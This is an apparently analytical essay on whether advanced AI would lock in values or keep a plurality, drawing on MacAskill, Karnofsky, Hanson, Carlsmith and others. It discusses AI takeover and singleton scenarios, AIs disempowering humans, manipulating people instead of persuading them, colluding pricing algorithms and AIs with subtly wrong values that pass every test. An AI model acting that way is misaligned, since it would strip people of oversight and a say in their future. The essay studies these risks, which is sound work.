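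Rebels usually succeed because soldiers or police join them or decline to stop them. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces let a huge crowd march past. Police AIs built for loyalty wouldn't hesitate, and a government with enough of them could also defeat rebels who had no support inside the state. This applies to each of several rival powers as much as to a singleton, but a rival could try to corrupt the police AIs from outside. Even for a dominant institution, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised.

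### Three ways a plurality could end

If AIs are loyal and don't age, most of the remaining pressure for change in a multipolar world comes from other powers. Karnofsky similarly thinks, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, that technology could greatly reduce the effects of ageing, disorder and natural disasters but seems less likely to end competition between societies. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, identifies three developments that could end this competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Each corresponds to a way a plurality of AI values could end.

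One power could conquer the others if it gained a large enough lead, or several powers could merge. Two AIs might design a successor that gave weight to both their goals. A merger needn't erase every difference. Scotland kept its own church and courts when it united with England in 1707. But an AI that merged completely would have nothing to fall back on if its successor's priorities weren't what it expected.

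The powers could instead stay separate and sign a treaty that none of them could break. Governments can break treaties now because they control their own armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably build their automated forces to obey an agreement, or have a third-party "treaty bot" enforce it. To verify this, each side would need to learn an AI's goals by inspecting it, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the arrangement worked, both sides might gain by avoiding a war, but the treaty could still bind them after both had come to regret it. A narrow treaty, such as one that banned a single weapon, would leave most disagreements unresolved. A treaty that covered every important dispute would lock in whatever bargain suited the powers when they signed, and would also be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

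Finally, each power could lock in its own values behind borders that nobody could cross by force. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill thinks a defensive advantage could last if defence were still ahead when technology stopped improving, particularly once powers had settled different star systems. That settlement could begin early, since he estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would use only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. A power could perhaps also protect itself by irrevocably committing its AIs to retaliate against any attack, even if retaliation would hurt it as well.

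Values behind such borders could become fixed without a dictator. MacAskill imagines religious zealots altering their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith, and communities pressing members to do the same with opinions they consider beyond question. People might also design their children, or their AIs, to agree with them. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works the same way, it could end once nobody died and every new mind agreed with the old ones.

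If a thousand equally powerful star systems each locked in a different value system, the effective number of value systems would be 1,000 and might stay there for millions of years. The powers could trade and even argue, but there would be no contestation between them, because nothing they said or did would change what any of them valued.

A treaty could produce the same result. Karnofsky says the major powers might divide up the galaxy and promise, perhaps enforceably, never to enter one another's territory.

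If none of this happened and competition continued, values might still become less varied. Assadi argues that technology has recently changed too fast for competition to eliminate all but the most advantageous institutions. If invention slowed, competition would have time to do so, and the winning practices might remain dominant indefinitely. Karnofsky likewise describes a galaxy full of ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings who do little except compete for resources. Such a world could contain many hostile powers that all valued nearly the same things.

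Assadi suggests multiplying probabilities to estimate the chance that nothing stops the competition. Suppose, for illustration, that a world government has a 40% chance of forming, strong coordination has a 40% chance if it doesn't, and a strong defensive advantage has a 40% chance if neither occurs. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.6³, or about 22%. To bring it below 1%, someone would have to give each development nearly an 80% chance. Dismissing continued competition therefore takes a lot of confidence, although that competition may not preserve many value systems.

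### The argument from time

A plurality could survive each of these dangers for centuries and still end eventually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will probably enter one given enough time. The earlier calculation about a singleton used the same reasoning, but here a permanent treaty or permanently settled borders would also count as stable states. If the chance of entering any such state is again 1% per century, the total chance is about 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99.99% over 100,000.

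Ten thousand years is a short time for a civilisation that might last millions. If AIs ran society a thousand times as fast as humans do, they might also get through ten thousand years' worth of politics in ten years.

The calculation assumes that no society ever leaves a permanent state. Suppose a society has a chance *a* of entering one in each century and a chance *b* of leaving it. In the long run, it spends a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its time there. If both chances are 1%, the fraction is half, and plurality keeps coming back. If the chance of leaving is only 0.1%, the fraction is about 91%. Karnofsky gives a reason to expect leaving to be much harder than entering. A society that rejects lock-in has repeated chances to change its mind, but one that wants lock-in for only a few years might make it permanent.

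The calculation also assumes that the danger never shrinks. If the chance starts at 1% per century and each century's chance is 2% smaller than the last, the total chance over all future time is only about 39%. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states that were once fairly likely have become permanently unlikely, society must already have stabilised in some way. That seems right, but what has stabilised might be harmless or even good. A world that had permanently protected the right to disagree would fit their description, and its values could still change. The argument from time makes it likely that something important will become fixed, but not necessarily values.

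A government also would not need to achieve permanence all at once. MacAskill describes one that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose there is a 5% risk of failure at each step. The government has about a 42% chance of completing 17 steps, by which time it would have lasted more than 1.3 million years. If each step secured only another 10 years, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 0.6%. Its chance of lasting therefore depends largely on whether it can use each period of security to obtain a longer one. A singleton could plausibly do this by improving its AIs' stability without competitive pressure. A power with rivals would find it harder, because its rivals would be using the same years to get stronger.

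### Doubts about lock-in

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes lock-in seriously but lists it as a weak point in his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his reasoning. He thinks most of the argument would hold without it, since this century could still be humanity's last chance to influence the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He also describes a future that remains open, perhaps because people have taken specific measures to enforce some diversity and even randomness.

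Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is more sceptical. MacAskill argued in a book that AIs could preserve values because they don't die. Hanson answers that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, and their values often change greatly. He also points out that software doesn't die, yet it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world, since we can easily imagine many immortals competing.

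These examples are weaker evidence against a lasting singleton than they seem. Firms change partly because their staff come and go, whereas the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would employ copies of the same AI. Old software usually fails because the computers and programs around it change, even though its own code doesn't. A singleton could prevent much of that change, at least if it were willing to stagnate. A power with rivals couldn't, so it would have to keep rewriting its AIs, which makes Hanson's objection much stronger in its case.

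Hanson also doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change. Finnveden and colleagues accept that it might not, and they propose fresh copies partly for that reason. But even a fresh copy has to learn enough to judge the case before it, and new facts can change what its goals seem to mean. Suppose the founders told an institution to protect every person. Centuries later, someone makes a thousand copies of a mind, runs them for an hour and merges them into one. An AI judge has to decide whether 999 people have died. The founders never considered this, so sensible copies of the judge might disagree. The institution could stop its AIs from splitting into factions by making one central ruling, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. But after ten thousand such rulings, it might be pursuing something the founders wouldn't recognise, even if no single ruling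 was clearly a mistake.

Heylighen argues that intelligence needs competing values to adapt. For example, a dieter eats freely when hungry but remembers the diet when less hungry, and the crack of a twig can make fear override every other concern. He thinks this inconsistency stops any one value from driving behaviour to extremes, and calls value pluralism "an essential mechanism" of adaptive intelligence. He believes an AI fixated on one goal would be too inflexible to cope with the real world.

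This argument is about competing values within one mind, not between rival powers. An institution could store and copy a mind with a thousand conflicting values as exactly as a mind with one, and the mixture would be locked in. Such a mind would be harder to supervise, however, because testers can't easily tell drift from ordinary flexibility when a different value prevails in each new situation. Heylighen's argument also gives a reason to expect rigid powers to lose to more adaptable rivals, but it gives less reason to expect a rigid power to fail once it has won and has no rivals to exploit its mistakes.

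Hanson thinks that trying to prevent a bad lock-in could itself cause one. MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries debating its values in safety before doing anything irreversible, and to limit competition in the meantime. He recognises that this means locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to enforce such a period could also make its own values permanent. He would rather let competition continue. He accepts that competition may also make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator.

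## Would competing AIs keep what makes human value change acceptable?

Even if many AI powers with different values last and keep changing one another's values, people might have good reason to reject that world. Whether they do depends on what makes value change among humans acceptable, and the existence of many value systems is only one possible answer.

### Six features of human value change

Humans have usually had several live value systems, meaning ones that people hold, act on and could still give up for another. People who live under one system can compare it with the others, and a mistake in one doesn't ruin everything. The effective number of value systems roughly measures how much variety there is, but it also counts frozen systems, which aren't live.

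Human values have also mostly changed slowly enough for people to respond. If a new custom takes twenty years to spread and a legislature takes two years to pass a law about it, the legislature can try ten times before the change is complete. If AIs adopt the custom within a month, the first law arrives almost two years too late. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* points out that changes which might take an organisation months can take days with AI, while laws and cultural norms still take much longer. The ability to respond depends on how fast laws are made relative to how fast values change, so AI advisers could help by making legislatures faster.

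People affected by a change can often take part in deciding it, with anything from a right to complain to a right to veto. This matters for fairness, but the same paper argues that it also affects whether institutions work. People who regard an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, get round it or leave, until it no longer coordinates anyone. AI leaders now publicly disagree about how much say humans should keep. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees favour handing authority to superintelligent systems in many cases, while executives at Meta and OpenAI spoke against any handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

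How people come to hold new values matters too. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith pointed out that people already treat rational debate as a good way to shape someone's values and brainwashing as a bad one. *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. It contrasts a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz, and goes to concerts until he loves it, with a woman whom a cult manipulates into loving it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommendation algorithm kept playing it falls in between. A change can be acceptable even if reasons didn't cause it. But even if Hanson is right that reasons have seldom caused people's values to change, people may want to be able to question, slow or stop a change while it is happening.

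Every human generation starts with much the same bodies, brains and needs. However strange people's great-grandchildren become, they will still feel pain and hunger, so they will have reasons of their own to keep the world livable for humans. AIs that learn from human writing may share part of this inheritance.

People can also undo some of their mistakes. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. Others are harder to reverse because infrastructure, habits and the need to do what everyone else does can keep a society in a bad arrangement long after people regret it.

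Most of these features concern how values change, not what they become. A person could accept a change that had all six and still dislike the result.

### The features in three worlds

The table compares an AI singleton that humans can't overrule with two worlds in which many AIs compete. In one, humans have no power that the AIs need to respect. In the other, humans can block or reverse decisions that matter to them, for example because they control courts, soldiers or the supply of chips. The table doesn't include estimates of how likely any of these worlds is.

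| Feature | AI singleton | Many AIs, powerless humans | Many AIs, humans with real power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several live value systems | Only if the AI allows them | Yes, if the AIs differ and can still change | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A pace that lets people respond | Only if the AI slows down for them | Unlikely, because slow AIs fall behind | Possible, if humans can slow every major power |
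| Participation by those affected | Only by permission | For AIs, but for humans only by permission | Yes |
| Some role for reasons | If the AI cares about them | Among AIs, perhaps | More likely, but not certain |
| A shared human starting point | Depends on training | Depends on training | Yes for humans, and depends on training for AIs |
| A chance to reverse mistakes | Only those the AI regards as mistakes | In part, by the AIs' standards | Yes, for many mistakes |

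A singleton could supply nearly everything on the list. It could slow down, listen to people and undo changes they regretted, but people would have no way to make it do so.

If many AIs replace the singleton and humans stay powerless, variety improves, provided that the AIs really differ. Today's rival models may differ less than their number suggests. Little else clearly improves for humans. The pace of change probably gets worse, because an AI that waited for humans to catch up would lose ground to its rivals. The AIs might argue with one another and make decisions together, but they would have little reason to consult people who could neither help nor hurt them. If they wanted humans to think differently, manipulation might be easier than persuasion. Whether the AIs start from anything human depends on how developers train them, not on how many there are.

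Rival AIs might also correct some of one another's mistakes, but they would decide what counted as a mistake. If AIs had covered most of the world's farmland with solar panels, perhaps none of them would consider it a mistake.

Competition can even keep a mistake going. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical San Francisco in 2027 where three AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that isn't there. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each AI does its own job perfectly. If one booking system stopped making phantom bookings while the others continued, it would only lose tables for its users. Pricing algorithms have already learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating,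 so several AIs can harm people together even when none of them is in charge.

Real human power would help with most of the list, but only if people could still use it well. The same paper describes radiologists who rely on an AI until their own skills fade. They confirm its suggestions, the AI learns from their confirmations, and they catch fewer of the errors it misses. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters who can't follow what AIs are doing could still refuse their proposals, but they wouldn't know which ones to refuse. Humans could also lose their power gradually, as Duvenaud and colleagues warn, even if every AI obeyed its instructions.

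A democratic world republic whose AIs obeyed the voters could have most of the six features, so not every feature requires several top powers. Having several competing AIs is therefore a poor substitute for human power, at least for someone who cares about all six.

### Rival office-supply maximisers

A defender of plurality could reply that a varied world is valuable in itself, whoever runs it. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers someone who expects many AIs with different values, rather than Yudkowsky's single AI dictator, and concludes that there is no problem. He asks what those AIs would value. One might want to maximize staples, another thumbtacks, and a third paperclips. They could fight, trade and make treaties, and their world would be plural in every sense. Carlsmith allows that this might be better than a world devoted to just one of these objects, but he doubts it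 would be much better, and he asks whether all the humans would still be dead.

Office supplies stand here for anything people would find worthless. The example is frightening only if AI values could miss nearly everything people care about. Yudkowsky argues that they easily could because value is "fragile", meaning that losing one ingredient can remove almost all of it. A future that kept everything except boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever, and one that lacked only consciousness might resemble Bostrom's unconscious economy.

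Suppose a society divides ten units of effort between pleasure and variety, and the value of the result is the two amounts multiplied together. The best division is five each, which gives 25. If an AI that cares only about pleasure can move just one unit from variety to pleasure, the value is 6 × 4 = 24, which is nearly as good. If the same AI has complete control, it moves everything to pleasure, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0. The AI's values are the same in both cases, but complete control lets it act on them more fully. If the value were the sum of the two amounts instead, it would be 10 in every case, and the AI's narrow preference would do no harm.

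So fragility depends both on how the parts of a good world fit together and on how hard someone pursues their values. Carlsmith explains the second point with a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which moral systems are like train lines that share a track for several stops and then go to opposite sides of the map. Along the shared track, it doesn't matter which system a person follows, because they all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Ordinary life mostly involves choices on which the systems agree, but an AI with enormous power could follow one system far past the point where they diverge.

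Carlsmith considers this argument incomplete and says Yudkowsky's side needs to explain much more about when and why similar values diverge. He also cites Grace's objection that a human face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks quite wrong without a nose, yet machine-learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. If training makes milder errors like these, a slightly wrong AI might produce a future that is odd rather than worthless.

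If good values are as narrow a target as Yudkowsky thinks, adding more AI value systems barely improves the chance of hitting it. Carlsmith compares them to extra darts that nobody has aimed well enough. Suppose each system independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being good. With a thousand systems, the chance that at least one is good is only about 0.1%. And if all thousand were equally powerful, a single good one would have only a thousandth of the power. Assuming that AI values will be complex, as human values are, doesn't help, because only a tiny fraction of complex value systems are good.

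The result changes if a wider range of values counts as good. If ten independent AI systems each have a 10% chance of having good values, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. But, as with governments that might go bad, adding more systems doesn't change the average share of power held by good ones. Variety therefore helps only if a small share of power can secure a large part of what matters. Control of a tenth of the world might be enough to keep humans alive and comfortable, but not enough to stop other AIs from mistreating conscious beings in the rest.

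Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, but argues that they needn't be unlikely, because people could aim for them. Very few ways of shaping metal make an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. This is a good answer to the dart comparison. It suggests focusing less on the number of AIs and more on whether their developers, and later the AIs themselves, are aiming at the right target. However, aeroplane engineers could see when a bad design didn't fly, and AI developers may not notice slightly wrong values, because an AI that has them may pass every test.

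People with good goals might not need to persuade everyone else. MacAskill's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility that groups with very different moral views could get close to the best future through compromise and trade. A staple-maximising AI, for example, might leave Earth's forests alone in exchange for a metal-rich asteroid. But it would need a reason to trade instead of taking both, so this depends on those who value the forests having some power.

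### From shared values to a balance of power

Carlsmith points out that the argument from fragile values, taken strictly, applies to humans too. Some of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience endlessly, or to live in a machine that simulated one. Yudkowsky treats both as ways to lose nearly all value. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends are no better than paperclip maximisers if they would keep their views on reflection.

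People with similar moral views can also want very different futures. Classical utilitarians, who want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who prioritize reducing suffering. But with complete control of the universe, classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of sentient life. Even two classical utilitarians might define pleasure slightly differently, and each would then consider the other's universe a waste.

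Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that nobody else is fit to hold power, not even one's own future self, because a book, a love affair or even indigestion might change one's values tomorrow. Carlsmith neither accepts this conclusion nor attributes it to Yudkowsky. He uses it to show that anyone who trusts other humans but not AIs must add something to the argument.

They could add that humans would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Soares has predicted that the first AI minds will be tangles of parts whose behaviour depends on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts, but human minds look much like that too. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves, their families and their communities. However long Bob reflects, he might never want for Sally what he wants for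 himself.

They could instead deny that small differences do so much damage. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips even with total power. If he is right, perfect agreement isn't necessary, and some imperfect AIs might do well too. How well they would do depends on how far their values are from human ones, which the argument from fragility doesn't measure.

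People have never relied on identical values to live together. Carlsmith writes that human coexistence involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as all-powerful dictators. Courts, elections, armies and the need to earn a living prevent nearly everyone from gaining that much power. He therefore suggests that AI alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power. In the calculation above, the AI that cared only about pleasure did almost no harm while it could move only one unit.

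Carlsmith warns that relying on a balance of power can be false comfort, because AI might destroy the balances that have protected people so far. A balance among AIs whose only goal is to make staples or thumbtacks would also protect only staples and thumbtacks. Values therefore still matter, because someone who cares about good things, whether human or AI, must be strong enough to defend them.

Being strong enough to defend something is different from ruling. Carlsmith gives the example of a neighbour who spends every afternoon in the back garden on a hobby that seems pointless. Other people could arrange the garden better, but most would agree that it is none of their business unless the neighbour tortured someone there. People have long divided up space in this way, through property rights, tolerance and a few firm prohibitions. A paperclip maximiser breaks these rules because everything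 outside its control could be made into paperclips, and someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy humans could break them for the same reason.

Carlsmith thinks such rules are valuable in themselves and help agents with different values avoid fighting. AIs might have reason to follow them too. But even a fair division might not last. His July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, considers whether good values are inherently a disadvantage in competition. The generous group of AIs described earlier lost nearly all its share of the world without anyone attacking it. If protecting what people care about requires some minimum level of power, a division that is safe now could become unsafe later.

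### More AIs and more people

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay accepts that people are likely to fare badly if every powerful agent is indifferent to them, but denies that every new agent with different values makes people worse off, which Carlsmith's point about power may seem to imply. If humans don't share one set of values, population growth also adds agents who want different things. Yet hardly anyone alive today would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though each person would have ten times the relative power.

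The commenter then applies this to AI by imagining 8 billion humans sharing the Earth with either 72 billion AIs of equal ability or 8 billion AIs that are each nine times as powerful as a human. In both cases, humans have 10% of the power. The commenter doubts that this would be bad for them, provided that the AIs aren't warlike, take part in human culture and don't unite against humans.

The argument works well for wealth. More workers can mean more inventions and more trade, so everyone may gain even as their shares shrink. If the AIs made the economy twenty times as large and humans owned a tenth of it, humans would be twice as rich as before.

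Safety depends more on relative power. Suppose humans start with 10% of all wealth, their wealth grows by 10% a year, and the AIs' wealth doubles every year. After ten years, humans are about 2.6 times as rich, but their share has fallen to about 0.03%. They could buy more of most things, but they might no longer be able to outbid AIs for land, win an election in which AIs voted, or deter an attack.

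Population growth also preserves shared needs, which AI growth would not. One person in 800 million and one person in 8 billion are both almost powerless alone, but they are protected because nearly everyone else needs the same things. Another commenter gave the example of oxygen, which almost no human wants to remove from the atmosphere. Beings that breathe would still hold all the power if the human population grew tenfold, but only 10% of it if AIs came to hold the other 90%. AIs might have a reason to remove oxygen, since it makes metal rust.

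The two commenters also disagreed about selfishness. The critic thought it would be terrible if all the people added to the population lied and stole whenever they could get away with it. The defender replied that selfish people mostly obey the law, because they deal with one another repeatedly and don't want a reputation for fraud. This is true only while victims and bystanders can punish fraud, and powerless humans couldn't.

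The comparison with population growth refutes the claim that any new agent with different values is a threat, but it doesn't show that humans would be safe as a shrinking minority. It is most convincing in a world where humans keep real power, because each of its conditions is easier to enforce there.

### Whether human value change deserves its reputation

All of this assumes that human value change has been acceptable, but much of it has had few of the six features. Hanson now emphasises how violent and unwelcome some of the largest changes were. In an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that most people in 1700 belonged to peasant village cultures of about a thousand people. Empires taxed them and conscripted their sons but cared little about how they lived. Governments later turned them into nations by force, often against local wishes.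 In France this happened largely in the late nineteenth century, when the state pressed villagers to adopt a shared language and measures and join a national market.

Hanson also thinks the result is dangerous. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers quickly enough for the bends. Natural selection does the steering, because cultures that adopt harmful customs shrink and their neighbours replace them. By "culture" he means norms that individuals can't easily change alone. A farmer can try a new plough alone, but can't change what the village expects of a marriage. Selection among such norms requires many separate cultures, and Hanson thinks the conditions for it have become much worse.

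| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands | A few hundred nations, under one global elite culture |
| Time for the population or economy to double | About 1,000 years | Under 20 years |
| Attitude to cultural change | Reluctance | Admiration for activists who bring it about |
| Pressure on failing cultures | War, famine and disease | Very little, apart from low birth rates |

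Hanson suspects that world culture has drifted into norms that will eventually make it shrink, and he regards falling birth rates as the clearest sign. If current trends continued, the world's population and economy would peak and decline, and innovation would almost stop. Small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish would take over within a few centuries. A group of 400,000 that doubled every twenty years would have about 13 billion members after 300 years. Hanson admits this projection is naive, since few trends last that long.

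Hanson's case for a single world culture is weaker than his case about birth rates. It rests partly on his impression that ambitious people from every country now act alike, and these people may not be typical of their countries. Some of his readers think variety is already growing again, as China becomes more powerful and online communities grow apart. Others point out that millions of people have joined the global culture by choice, often at great risk. Hanson also doesn't use "maladaptive" to mean "bad". A culture could treat its people well for centuries and still disappear because they had too few children.

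Hanson, though, thinks that humans are already close to having one value system, at least for the norms that matter most, and that AIs might restore some variety. If he is right, critics of AI succession are drawing a misleading contrast when they make the usual claim that humans have many value systems and AIs might have one.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson isn't certain that competing AIs would keep what makes human value change acceptable. He expects selection among AIs to be fierce, because easy copying would keep their wages near subsistence. AI cultures could then fail through poverty and war, as peasant cultures did. Cheap travel and communication would push AIs towards a single culture, but differences in how groups handle the transition to AI might add variety. Hanson sees no reason why AIs would drift less than humans, and he expects them to change much faster.

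*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is somewhat more hopeful. It suggests that people might let capitalism shape AI cultures more freely than their own. But people who loved AIs too much might protect them from competition, and people who feared them too much might force them to follow human culture. A reader objected that the most obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be to cut humans out altogether.

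The objection shows that Hanson's standard differs greatly from the six features. He wants cultures to survive, which he thinks requires many cultures and strong selection among them. A world of competing AIs could meet both conditions even if the AIs changed too fast for humans to respond, ignored human arguments and gave humans no part in decisions. Hanson openly accepts much of this. He says people should accept digital minds changing their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without digital minds, even if the change happens far more quickly.

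The history of forced change also supports the critic in one respect. When people learn that schools punished children for speaking Breton or Occitan, many think it was wrong, usually because the families had no say and the loss is hard to reverse. So people do judge human history by features like these. Hanson's examples show that human value change has often failed this test, but they don't show that the test is mistaken.

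Those examples also differ from AI succession because the losers' descendants could sometimes join the winners. The French state gave the villagers little choice, but their children could learn French, vote, become officials and help decide what France did next. Not every conquered people had that chance, and colonists killed or drove out many of them. The chance also depended on both sides being human. Humans couldn't join AI successors just by learning a language. Hanson has long expected that some could join by copying their minds onto computers, but until that is possible, biological humans will depend on whatever power they have kept.
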